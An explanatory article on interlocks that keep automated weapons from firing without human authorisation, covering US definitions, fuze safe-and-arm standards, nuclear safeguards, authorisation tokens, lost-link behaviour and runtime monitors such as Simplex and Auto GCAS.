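# Interlocks that stop automated weapons from firing without authorisation

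## What is a fire-authorisation interlock, and what must it stop?

A fire-authorisation interlock is a device or program inside a weapon that blocks firing until a person with the power to permit force has validly authorised it for this target and at this time. Like other interlocks, it makes an action impossible until a stated condition holds, just as a switch keeps a microwave oven from running while its door is open.

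Such locks matter more as weapons carry out more of an attack by themselves. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area and then dives onto a target), and it can reportedly find, choose and attack targets with no operator involved. When software can do all of that, a weapon can fire without a person's consent. To keep consent a condition of firing, either engineers have to build the requirement into the machine or commanders have to order the crew to obtain consent.

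### From detection to firing

Suppose an uncrewed ground vehicle with a missile launcher is monitoring a road. Its sensors pick out a moving object from the background (detection), and software then assigns the object to a category, such as lorry or tank (classification). Some systems classify objects using rules that engineers wrote by hand, while others use a classifier that learned patterns from training data. The system also joins successive sensor readings of the same object into a track, which is a running record of the object's position, speed, heading and current category. The order of these steps can vary, since a system may open a track before it assigns a category, and it may change the category as better readings come in.

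The next step is target selection, which the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. This directive, numbered 3000.09, governs such weapons in the American forces. Either a person or software can select the target.

A fire authorisation is a decision by an empowered person to permit force against a stated target or set of targets, within stated limits. It is a separate step from selecting a target, even where one operator does both with a single press of a button. A crew member who approves a target outside his authority has selected it but has not authorised it. Similarly, a permission that covers a road until noon has expired by one o'clock.

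Arming and firing follow. A missile system arms in two places. The launcher's firing circuit goes live before launch, but the warhead can detonate only afterwards, once a safe-and-arm device senses the physical conditions of a real launch, such as sustained acceleration.

A lock can sit at almost any point along this line. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists several controls on how a weapon may operate, including restrictions on the type of target, limits on time and area, deactivation, and fail-safe mechanisms. Engineers can turn many of these into locks. At target selection, a filter can exclude every track outside the permitted categories. At authorisation, a program can check an authorisation token (a digitally authenticated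 message that carries the permission and its limits) against the track, the clock and the vehicle's position. At arming, a physical switch can keep power out of the firing circuit. Just before firing, a runtime monitor (a simple, separate program or circuit) can check the main system's command and block it. A lock can even act after launch, if the munition can abandon an attack that has run past its time limit or left its permitted area.

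What an interlock can stop depends on where it is placed. A switch in the firing circuit comes last, so it can block a shot whichever earlier component failed. But it carries only current, so once closed it will allow a shot at the wrong vehicle as well as the right one. A software check at the authorisation step can compare the target, time and place with what the person permitted, but it can't stop a shot caused by a fault between the check and the launcher. Because each can stop failures that the other would miss, there is a case for using both.

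The safe-and-arm device is also an interlock, but it tests only whether the weapon has really been launched. A real launch that nobody authorised would satisfy it.

### Unauthorised and mistaken engagements

An unauthorised engagement is the use of a weapon without a valid fire authorisation covering that target, place and time. Suppose the vehicle is tracking an enemy tank, and the operator has seen it but not yet decided whether to fire. If a software fault issues the fire command and the missile launches, the engagement is unauthorised, even if the tank was a lawful target and the operator would have approved the shot ten seconds later.

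Suppose instead that the system labels a combine harvester as a tank. The operator looks at the label and a blurred image, and approves. The permission is genuine, current and within its area, and the missile hits exactly the object on the operator's screen. This is a mistaken engagement, meaning an authorised use of a weapon that hits something the authorising person did not mean to hit.

An authorisation interlock that works perfectly prevents the first case but not the second. In the harvester case, every condition it checks was met. Preventing that death requires something else, such as a better classifier, a clearer picture, or an operator with time to doubt what the screen shows. Anyone who claims that a weapon is safe because it "cannot fire without human approval" is confusing the two cases.

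Official vocabulary mostly does the same. The Department of Defense uses the single term "unintended engagement" for force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. The harvester clearly fits this definition. The tank is a harder case, because commanders may well have intended to attack it, but only later and after a decision. A soldier who deliberately fires beyond his authority also hits what he intended. The department's term classifies engagements by their result, whereas an interlock can act only on whether permission is present before firing.

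The border between the two kinds of engagement depends on the terms of the permission. If an operator authorises "vehicles in this valley today", a missile that strays from a tank to a passing lorry has still hit an authorised target. If the permission names one track, a two-minute window and a box a few hundred metres wide, many of the same errors fall outside it, and an interlock can stop them. Narrower authorisations therefore let an interlock stop more errors, but they also have drawbacks.

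### False release and false refusal

An interlock can fail in two ways. A false release lets the weapon fire when it should not, for example when the check accepts a permission that expired five minutes earlier. A false refusal stops the weapon from firing when it should, as when a garbled message or failed relay prevents a launch that the operator approved in time.

Most measures that make false releases rarer make false refusals more common. If a designer adds a second check and requires both to pass, an improper shot needs two errors, but an error in either check can block a proper shot. A shorter-lived permission leaves less time for the scene to change while it is valid, but is more likely to expire before the weapon is in position. Defaulting to "no fire" when power or radio contact fails also prevents some false releases and causes some false refusals. Better parts, such as a more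 accurate clock, can reduce both errors. With parts of a given quality, though, the designer is largely choosing which error to have more of. The number of extra false refusals for each false release prevented depends on failure rates and on whether the checks share a weakness.

A lock that never opened would have no false releases, but it would make the weapon useless. The Department of Defense directive accounts for this by defining minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, which "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets." The directive does not set a numerical threshold for "acceptable".

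Refusing to fire can also be dangerous. If a ship's defensive launcher refuses a valid command when a missile is seconds away, the crew may die. In a drone sent to attack a parked aircraft, the same fault usually means only a missed opportunity. The right balance between preventing unauthorised firing and ensuring that valid commands work therefore depends on the weapon, and calling an interlock "fail-safe" means little without specifying which outcome its designers considered safe.

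### Approval, supervision and the US definitions

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, sorts systems by the type of control a human has over them. In semi-autonomous operation, or "human in the loop", the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for approval. In supervised operation, or "human on the loop", it continues unless the person intervenes. In fully autonomous operation, the person cannot observe and intervene in time. If the operator does not respond, a semi-autonomous weapon therefore does not fire, but a supervised one can. If the radio link fails, a weapon that needs approval for each target stops attacking, while a supervised one continues unless it has a further lock.

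Scharre calls the approval step a natural fail-safe, since a person can halt a malfunctioning weapon before it does more damage. A supervisor can also halt the weapon, but only after a delay, because the signal takes time to travel and the supervisor needs time to notice the problem and decide what to do. The harm done in the meantime depends on how dangerous the task is and how long correction takes. In Scharre's extreme case, an autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until its magazine is empty. He grants that people make errors and that semi-autonomous weapons also fail, so his claim is about how much damage a failure can do before someone stops it.

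A supervised or fully autonomous weapon can still have a fire-authorisation interlock, but it serves a different purpose. As Boulanin and colleagues point out, the user of an autonomous weapon does not know, when switching it on, the specific target or the exact time and place of the force that will follow. The user can therefore only authorise force in advance, against a set of possible targets. The interlock can restrict the weapon to the target category, area and hours authorised. Nobody looks at the particular object about to be struck, so the interlock cannot confirm that someone has.

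The official American categories are similar, except that they count supervised weapons as autonomous. The Department of Defense defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator." It calls the supervised kind operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, and their operators must be able to end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. On Just Security's reading, Israel's Harpy drone, which could already detect and attack radar emitters in the early 1990s, arguably met the definition of an autonomous weapon.

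A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may use autonomy to find, track and identify possible targets, rank selected targets, time the shot and guide the munition to its target, provided the operator still decides which targets to engage. US policy does not require a person to approve each shot from either kind of weapon. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that the rule that humans exercise judgment over the use of force does not require a human in the loop. A person may assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

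A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class or a model of tank. Just Security considers a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the definition does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one. The problem is harder for whoever builds the interlock, because it can enforce only limits that a machine can test. A machine can test for "those tanks" if the system has kept an unbroken track on each of them. "Any tank in this rectangle" is easy to test, but it comes very close to the general class that the department rules out.

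These definitions may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the deadline was 3 September. As of early October 2026, no new text appears to be public, which leaves the 2023 wording as the latest available.

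### A lock or a rule

The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon fully able to choose its own targets may therefore qualify if the department means to use it only that way. Just Security reports that some weapons now in service are semi-autonomous in this sense, by doctrine and policy alone. Its paraphrase of the definition is stronger than the directive's wording, because a weapon that "can" engage only what an operator has selected would need a lock to stop it from engaging anything else.

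In one case, the directive describes procedures that serve the purpose of an interlock. Its semi-autonomous category includes homing munitions that find their target after launch. For these, the Department of Defense relies on tactics, techniques and procedures to make it as likely as possible that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets within its reach are ones the operator selected. The definition does not require a device on the munition to check this.

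A rule works only if the operator knows it, remembers it under fire and chooses to obey it. An interlock needs none of that, but it enforces only the conditions its designers thought of, while a person following a rule can notice that something else is wrong. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether an interlock or a rule is preventing a weapon from firing. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final call on each potential target. Just Security attributes this to "system design and standard operating procedure" together. If the design enforces the requirement, the drone cannot attack without the operator's consent, but if only the procedure does, the drone is capable of it and a change of orders would be enough to allow it.

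The value of these interlocks depends on three questions. The first is whether a lock is worth having where a rule would be enough. The second is how reliable the locks are, and how anyone could demonstrate it, since a false release should be so rare that testers may never see one. The third concerns learned targeting. The operator who approved the harvester relied on a category supplied by software, but that category stayed the same while he decided. A learned classifier may change the category after the approval, and it is then unclear what the person has authorised or what the lock should do.

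## How does hardware stop a weapon from firing?

A weapon fires when energy or a signal travels from one part of it to another. In a rifle, a spring drives the firing pin into the cartridge. In a missile, current reaches the rocket motor's igniter, and at the target a shock wave passes from a small explosive charge to the large one in the warhead. A hardware interlock blocks such a path, for example with a metal plate between two explosives or an open switch in a circuit. It unblocks the path only when something physical happens, such as a person turning a key or the acceleration of launch pushing a weight against a spring.

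An open gap stops a mistaken command from any earlier component. Engineers who design fuzes, the parts of munitions that set off the explosive, apply this formally in fault tree analysis, which traces how component failures could combine to cause an accident. *Proving Fuze Safety*, a US Army briefing (Redington, 2024), explains that an analyst may assume the software controlling a trigger fails every time, as long as a hardware condition in series with it rarely fails and the whole system still meets the safety requirement. Safety then depends entirely on the hardware, so engineers have to prove little about the code.

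### Inside a safe-and-arm device

The main explosive in a warhead is hard to set off, so designers use a small, sensitive detonator whose shock wave passes through intermediate charges to the main one. Heat, a knock or static electricity can set off the detonator in a storeroom. The usual safeguard is a solid barrier between the detonator and the next charge, as Fowler (1999) describes in *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles*, a report from the US Navy's weapons centre at China Lake. If the detonator goes off early, the barrier stops the shock wave and the warhead does not explode. Arming the weapon means moving the barrier aside, or turning an intermediate charge into line.

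In a guided missile with a mechanical device, two locks hold a rotor in the safe position before launch, and either could hold it alone. One lock may open when the crew commits to the launch, though Fowler accepts a launch signal for this purpose only if it irreversibly commits the munition to completing the launch. The other lock opens under acceleration. As the motor pushes the missile forward, a weight inside the device lags behind, compresses a spring and frees the rotor. The same acceleration supplies the energy that turns the rotor, so a missile in storage lacks the energy to turn it.

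The rotor takes time to come into line, and by then the missile should have left the safe-separation envelope, the space around the launcher where a detonation would endanger the crew. A signal from the target sensor can set off the warhead only once the rotor is in line. The device can distinguish a launch from an accident, such as a crate falling off a lorry, by how long the acceleration lasts. Both involve sharp acceleration, but in a fall it lasts only an instant, whereas a rocket motor keeps pushing.

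If the motor fails and the acceleration doesn't last long enough, the device stays safe and the warhead lands without exploding. Fowler does not blame the fuze in this case, because it worked as designed. He counts any unintended arming as a safety failure, even if nothing explodes, because a single stray firing signal would then be enough to detonate the warhead.

### Two conditions, and why they must differ

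According to Redington, fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off accidentally. The requirement for two independent launch conditions began with the fuzes of the Second World War and remains in MIL-STD-1316, the American military standard for fuze safety.

According to Fowler, who worked from an earlier edition of the rule, a fuze must have at least two independent safety features that prevent unintentional arming, and different physical conditions must release them. At least one of those conditions must arise after the munition first moves. Designers should also avoid relying on conditions that the munition may meet before the launch begins.

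Two features are independent if the failure of one leaves the other intact. Fowler concedes that total independence is impossible. For example, two mechanical locks in a common housing both depend on the housing staying whole. He also shows an electronic device that waits for two separate events, a decision to launch and the missile's first manoeuvre. The device receives each event only as a steady voltage, so one stray voltage on the input lines could satisfy both conditions. A simpler mistake is to let a spring pull the barrier towards the armed position with only one catch holding it back, because the weapon then arms itself if the catch fails.

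The choice of conditions matters as much as their number. Fowler wants a condition that occurs at no other point in the weapon's life and that the device can sense without intermediate electronics that might distort it. He warns against conditions that the weapon itself produces. For instance, a missile's battery can activate by accident, which would open a lock that responds to battery power. Requiring the conditions to occur in a set order and within a short time makes an accidental release less likely.

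Launch acceleration meets most of these demands. Fowler reports that the Navy had put more than 175,000 devices of its Mark Series into service without a safety failure, beginning with one developed in 1957 for the Terrier missile. He credits launch acceleration for much of that record. The figure comes from inside the Navy and concerns weapons with an unusually distinctive launch. A bomb's fall from an aircraft produces fewer unique conditions, so bomb fuzes tend to be more complicated.

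### Electronic devices and the current standard

Many newer safe-and-arm devices prevent firing electrically instead of with a movable barrier. They contain only insensitive explosives, and they need a strong and very specific electrical pulse to start the detonation. A capacitor stores the energy for that pulse, and switches keep it from charging. Fowler treats a sufficiently charged capacitor as the equivalent of a barrier that has moved aside.

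An ordinary (static) switch can fail in the closed position and let current through. Designers therefore also use dynamic switches, which pass energy only while they keep switching on and off. If a dynamic switch sticks in either position, charging stops. The Navy guidance that Fowler cites accepts one dynamic safety feature in place of two static ones.

Janow (2012), then chair of the Army's fuze safety board, presented a stricter draft in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*. For most devices without a barrier, it required at least two safety features to control at least three breaks in the energy path, including at least one static and one dynamic break. At least two separate logic devices had to control them. Designers also had to isolate the safety features from the munition's other functions. Where they could not, any component or software that helped to release a safety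 feature had to meet the fuze standard, so a processor that both steers the munition and releases a lock would have to satisfy the fuze reviewers.

The final version of that draft is Revision F, the Department of Defense's *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria for* (2017), which replaced a 1998 edition. Its foreword makes the safety and arming requirements mandatory. The main changes it lists include a new paragraph on logic devices, new guidance for fuzes without a barrier, and a definition of common-cause failures, in which one fault or event disables several safeguards together. The department validated the edition in February 2023 through *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023). *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026) lists Revision F as the latest published edition, though work on Revision G has started. The central rule has stayed the same as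 the technology has changed, and Redington, who cites Revision F, still describes safety as depending on two independent environments.

This scheme suits small armed drones poorly. A quadcopter takes off gently, hovers, and may return with its munition still attached, so launch forces can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary flight. Fowler had already noted that an acceleration-operated device is useless on a munition that never exceeds 1 g. Ostar-Exel and Picinic report new guidance, JOTP-057, for remotely controlled fuzes on armed drones, meant to make them safe and recoverable. They also cite a July 2025 memorandum that gives American weapons boards 30 days to answer requests to arm small drones. With a remotely controlled fuze, an operator's command must partly replace the launch forces that help release the lock in a missile. The lock then depends partly on whether the command is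 genuine, and springs and weights can't check that.

A lock on the rocket motor's igniter keeps a missile on its launcher, which a lock on the warhead does not do. A companion standard, *MIL-STD-1901A*, covers the igniter lock. It allows the ignition system to arm only as a consequence of a valid launch or a confirmation that someone intends to launch. The system must also have no single point of failure before or at the start of arming. But the confirmation of intent is only a signal, and someone without authority can also send it.

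### Codes, strong links and weak links

Nuclear weapons have separate devices to prevent unauthorised use and accidental detonation. The permissive action link, which guards against unauthorised use, is a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe, where allied troops operated some of the launchers. Those troops, a rebellious crew or a thief might have possession of a weapon, but they would not have the code.

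Higher authorities hold the code to the weapon's lock and release the code only with an order, so entering it is evidence of permission. Later versions of the lock also disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. The lock checks only whether the code is correct, not whether the person entering it obtained it properly, and it gives no protection if a crew leaves it open.

Accidents require a different safeguard from codes, because a fire or crash can melt insulation, crush components and send stray current where no designer expected it. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. In one of them, the break-up set off much of the sequence that a deliberate release would have started, including the opening of its parachute. Several of the bomb's safety devices were designed to respond to the conditions of a release, and the crash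 had reproduced those conditions. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that only one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe in the United States.

American designers responded in the following decades with strong links and weak links. In these designs, a barrier that keeps out electrical energy encloses the components needed for a nuclear detonation. Energy is meant to pass through the barrier only by way of strong links, rugged switches that stay open unless they receive a unique signal. The signal is a long pattern of two kinds of pulse, chosen so that a short circuit, lightning or a damaged computer would be extremely unlikely to produce it. Typically one strong link needs a signal that represents a human decision to use the weapon, and another needs a signal that the weapon generates only after sensing the right kind of flight.

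The strong link's pattern must be one that an accident could not produce, but it does not have to be secret, unlike the code of a permissive action link, which must be hard to guess. Anyone with proper access to the controls can send the pattern, whether or not they are authorised to fire. A strong link therefore protects against accidents and does not serve as a second permissive action link.

A strong link cannot survive every fire, so designers pair it with a weak link, a component such as a capacitor that the weapon needs in order to detonate. The weak link fails permanently under heat that the strong link can still withstand. Designers place the two close together so that both face the same conditions. As the temperature rises, the weak link should fail first and disable the weapon before the strong link can let energy through. The weapon then cannot detonate even on a valid command,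 which is the right outcome for a burning nuclear bomb.

### The key on the ship and the stop on the gun

Conventional automated weapons rely on simpler hardware. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, tracks aircraft and missiles and can launch interceptors at them. Its crew can set it to fire automatically at any target that meets criteria they have approved in advance. The fire inhibit switch, which a crew member operates with a key, sits between the computers and the launchers. When the key is in the inhibit position, the hardware blocks any firing command from the computers.

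A key that controls all of a ship's weapons together can stop them from firing because of a software fault, a mistaken console entry or an automatic mode that somebody forgot to turn off. But once the captain has ordered the key turned to permit firing at an incoming missile, it also permits a launch at an airliner that the computers have misclassified. In automatic operation, someone would have to notice the error and turn the key back in time.

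Some locks keep a gun from hitting the aircraft or ship that carries it. During the First World War, engineers fitted fighter aircraft with gear that kept the machine gun from firing while a propeller blade was in front of the muzzle. On a warship, a gun that can follow an aircraft across the sky can also point at the ship's own mast. A mechanical stop prevents this by blocking the gun's movement beyond a certain angle. A firing cut-out lets the gun swing through the dangerous arc but breaks the firing circuit while the gun is there, so it can follow a target past the mast and resume firing on the other side.

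Cut-outs and stops both work without any information about the target. They depend only on the barrel's angle and a map of what must not be hit, so they can reliably protect a fixed object such as a mast but not a moving friendly boat. A cut-out can fail if a slipped gear or faulty sensor gives it the wrong angle. A stop needs no measurement, but it has to be strong enough to resist the motor that turns the gun.

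On 12 October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired towards the neighbouring guns in its line, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than ten others. The gun could operate under computer control, and early press reports described a robot cannon firing out of control until its magazines were empty. Later accounts described one short burst. The military inquiry, whose findings the defence minister announced in early 2008, blamed an undetected mechanical failure, reportedly a sheared pin in the mechanism that turns the gun. Whether the automatic controls played any part remained disputed.

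Whichever account of the deaths is right, no stop kept the barrels from pointing at the other crews when the gun fired, and no cut-out broke the circuit. The neighbouring guns were in known, fixed positions, which is the easiest case for such devices. A working stop on that side would have kept the barrels off those soldiers whether the fault began in a computer or a pin, as long as the stop did not depend on the part that broke.

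### A remote trigger with a hardware barrier

None of the conventional devices described so far asks for a decision about an individual target. US patent 11946710, *System and method for authorizing and executing safe semi-autonomous engagement* (2024), comes closer. It describes an uncrewed combat vehicle whose software finds targets and aims the weapon, while a distant operator approves each engagement. The vehicle's fire control system fires only when three signals are present together:

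- an activation signal, by which the operator hands control of the weapon to the software
- an arming signal, which the operator sends to approve an engagement
- a trigger signal, which the targeting software generates

Only the arming signal has a hardware barrier at each end, one at the operator's panel and a matching one in the vehicle. A physical switch on the panel connects to the first barrier, and the two barriers form a closed loop over the radio link. The system checks its communication channels continuously, and a lost connection or serious transmission error shuts off the affected signal, which leaves the weapon in a safe state. The vehicle also reports the actual condition of its arming circuit, so the operator can see whether it is live.

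An engagement begins when the operator loads the rules for detection and firing in the area and activates the software. The software scans a sector, reports objects detected above a set confidence level and locks on to one. It then sends the operator still images, the object's category and a map showing the target, the weapon and friendly forces. To approve, the operator selects a gun or a missile and sends the corresponding arming signal. The software runs final checks, notifies the operator that it is about to fire and issues the trigger signal.

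This arrangement would prevent the unauthorised engagement described earlier, in which a software fault launches a missile at a tank while the operator is still deciding. The faulty trigger signal would reach the fire control system without an arming signal, so the weapon would not fire. The inventors argue that if an error occurs in any one unit, two others will still prevent unintended firing. This holds only if the units fail independently, and the patent supports it with a description of the architecture rather than test results. All three signals also depend on decisions made at a single operator's panel, so the barrier offers little protection against an operator who exceeds his authority.

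### Is it still the same target?

The arming signal in the patented system carries approval and the choice of weapon, but not the target. The inventors call it "paramount" that the weapon use the authorisation against the object for which the software requested it, and they rely on software to ensure this. Before firing, the program checks whether it has kept a high-confidence lock throughout, whether the approval arrived in time and whether the system has remained stable. The inventors also suggest position limits for the target.

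Suppose the operator approves a shot at a tank, and smoke then drifts across the road. When it clears, the software locks on to a lorry that was behind the tank and wrongly records the lock as unbroken. The activation signal and the operator's genuine arming signal are both present, and the software adds the trigger. The missile goes to the lorry even though all the hardware is working correctly.

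Everything a hardware lock measures, such as voltage or acceleration, is the same for a shot at the tank and a shot at the lorry, so better switches would not help. Distinguishing the two targets requires sensors and software, and fuze standards largely do not cover that task. Fowler notes that the safety requirements of MIL-STD-1316 normally do not apply to the part of a fuze that detects the target, and the numerical limits that Redington lists apply only until the munition is a safe distance from the people who launched it.

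The reason for attacking an object can also disappear while the object stays the same. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) warned that an uncrewed system without direct human control might use a weapon against a target that was no longer hostile, where a person could have recognised the change and held back. If the tank's crew climb out with their hands raised after the operator has sent the arming signal, the circuit stays closed until the operator opens it or a time limit expires.

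## How does software check that a shot is authorised?

Unlike a circuit, a program can compare a shot with the terms of a permission. The program needs those terms in a form it can read and proof that they came from a person entitled to set them, and an authorisation token supplies both.

### From an order to a token

Suppose an uncrewed vehicle with a missile launcher is following a tank, which its software has recorded as track 14. At 10:00 an officer with authority over the launcher approves a shot. The officer's console turns the approval into a short message containing:

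- the identity of the issuer
- the identifier of this particular launcher
- the target, track 14, and a box of ground 300 metres wide that it must be in
- the limits, one missile between 10:00 and 10:02
- a serial number, higher than that of any earlier message to this launcher
- an authentication code

The console calculates the authentication code from the rest of the message and a secret key. If anyone changes a single digit of the expiry time, the code no longer matches, and a forger without the key cannot calculate a new one. With digital signatures, the vehicle holds only a second, public key that can check codes but cannot create them, so an enemy who captures the vehicle cannot use that key to issue orders to others. Hall (2017) warned in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that in the worst case a cyber attack could let an enemy take control of an autonomous weapon. Authentication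 stops an enemy from doing this with false orders, but it does not protect the software itself from attack.

Authentication cannot catch a repeated message, because an exact copy of a genuine order carries a genuine code. Repeats can happen without an enemy, since a radio relay may deliver the same message twice. The vehicle therefore stores the highest serial number it has accepted and rejects any message whose number is not higher. The expiry time alone is not enough, because a second copy could arrive within the two minutes and release a second missile.

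Current American guidance includes several of these features. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives general safety rules to people who design, buy and operate uncrewed systems. It recommends that each weapon have a unique identifier and respond only to arming and firing commands that contain it. Firing should require at least two independent, validated messages in the right order, each produced by a separate action, so that one mistaken action cannot release a weapon. The weapon should also be able to work out what order the controller sent the messages in, because a radio network may rearrange them.

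A valid code proves only that the message came from a device holding the key, not that the right officer was at the console or had looked at the target. A token can also record the sensor evidence and software version used for the approval, which matters once a system can change its own target labels.

### A rule that refuses by default

The vehicle applies one test when the token arrives and another just before launch:

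```
accept the token if   its authentication code is valid
                 and  its issuer may authorise this weapon
                 and  its weapon identifier is this weapon's
                 and  its serial number > highest accepted so far

allow the shot if     the vehicle has accepted the token
                 and  the target is the track in the token
                 and  the target is inside the area in the token
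                 and  start time <= now
                 and  predicted impact time <= expiry time
                 and  shots fired < shots allowed
                 and  no cancellation has arrived

in every other case   refuse
```

The software treats a missing or unreadable value as a failed condition. A program that fires unless it detects a reason not to behaves the same way while everything works, but differently when something breaks. If the clock stops, that program cannot detect that the token has expired, so it fires, while a program that must first confirm the token is still valid does not.

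The U.S. Department of Defense says that after rejecting an invalid command, the vehicle should report the rejection and take a predefined action. Without the report, the operator would keep waiting for the weapon to fire.

The rule tests the predicted time of impact because a missile launched legitimately at 10:01:50 may land after the permission has run out. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate the general problem with the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything, so it is still in what they call the constraint set, the states that break no rule at this moment. But it cannot stop in time, so it is outside the safe set, the smaller group of states from which the system can keep obeying the rules for ever. A check on a weapon has to use the safe set because a refusal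 after launch has no effect unless the missile can abandon its attack.

The test depends on the tracking software keeping each number on the right object. If the software moves the number 14 from the tank to a lorry inside the box, the lorry then matches the token and the program allows the shot.

Unlike the others, one condition does not block the shot by default. The vehicle can check only that no cancellation has arrived, so the condition is met whether the officer has no objection or the radio has failed.

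### When the link is lost

A weapon that loses contact with its operator can abort, hold or continue. If it aborts, it disarms and goes to a preset location. If it holds, it keeps watching the target but does not fire until contact returns. If it continues, it may still fire under the permission it already has.

A U.S. Department of Defense guide recommends that an uncrewed system revert to a safe state if it unexpectedly loses contact for a set time, and that the control unit alert the operator immediately. Choosing a safe state takes some thought. The guide describes an uncrewed boat that went into its preset safe state with a snapped steering cable and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. It also warns of ground vehicles that keep rolling downhill when communications fail, and of systems that return to their own side still armed.

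Under the same guide, a weapon that has unexpected communications trouble should not choose and attack targets that a person has not already selected, and permissions for targets already selected should expire after a time suited to the mission. A drone with a valid token for one radar may therefore finish its attack on that radar, but may not look for another.

If the vehicle continues after losing its link, nobody can withdraw its permission to fire. Suppose the link fails at 10:00:30. At 10:01 the tank's crew surrender and the officer cancels the order, but the cancellation never reaches the vehicle, which fires twenty seconds later. Only the token's expiry time limits how long the cancelled permission stays in force. A two-minute token keeps that period short, but a munition that must fly for an hour to reach its target needs a token that lasts at least an hour, and cancelling the order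 during that time may have no effect.

Designers can shorten the exposure by making the permission lapse unless the console renews it every few seconds. Any gap in radio coverage then causes a false refusal, and an enemy can disarm the weapon by jamming the link. If the permission instead continues when the link is lost, jamming prevents the operator from stopping the weapon. The choice depends on how dangerous a false refusal would be, so the case for continuing is stronger for a launcher defending a ship than for a drone attacking parked aircraft.

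Regaining contact can also cause problems. In another of the department's examples, a drone is instructed to fly home if it loses contact, and it receives a command to fire just before the link drops. When contact returns, the drone and its weapons should default to the planned or expected state. The department also suggests limiting how long an undelivered message stays valid, so that an old order to fire does not arrive after the situation has changed.

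### Why the check belongs in a separate program

Targeting software is large, developers revise it often, and parts of it may have been trained on data. If the authorisation check is a few lines inside that software, a fault elsewhere in the program can skip those lines or overwrite their result. A runtime monitor avoids this by running the check separately, preferably on its own processor, and can block the main program's command.

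A separate monitor is also easier to verify, because it only has to compare a few values, not find tanks in smoke. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the monitor becomes no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work when the main controller changes. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on driverless cars, states that this advantage holds only if the monitor is properly isolated and its check is sufficient to ensure safety.

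The best-known version of the idea is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It runs an advanced controller, which performs better but has not been proved safe, alongside a simple, conservative baseline controller. A decision module leaves the advanced controller in charge as long as the baseline controller could still recover from whatever happens next, and switches to the baseline before recovery becomes impossible. As *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains, engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance, but not the advanced controller.

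*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes an architecture that checks commands while the system runs, so even the baseline controller does not have to be proved safe. In one case study, neural networks flying groups of F-16 fighters occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

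In a weapon, the targeting software acts as the advanced controller, and the baseline action is to leave the firing circuit open. This is much easier than steering an aircraft out of danger because it requires no calculation.

The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind since 2014, with the pilot as the unverified controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, monitors a fighter's flight path and takes over only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolling the wings level and pulling up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

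Sources differ on how many aircraft and pilots Auto GCAS has saved. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 12 saves involving 13 pilots. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reported that the system had saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s. But Lockheed Martin considers only one of the three F-22 events a definite save, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

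Even the lowest count of saves is good evidence that a separate monitor can take control correctly in real emergencies. But the counts do not measure how often the system intervened needlessly or failed to prevent a crash. Needless intervention matters to pilots in combat, and Air Combat Command lists a requirement that the system activate only when a collision would otherwise follow.

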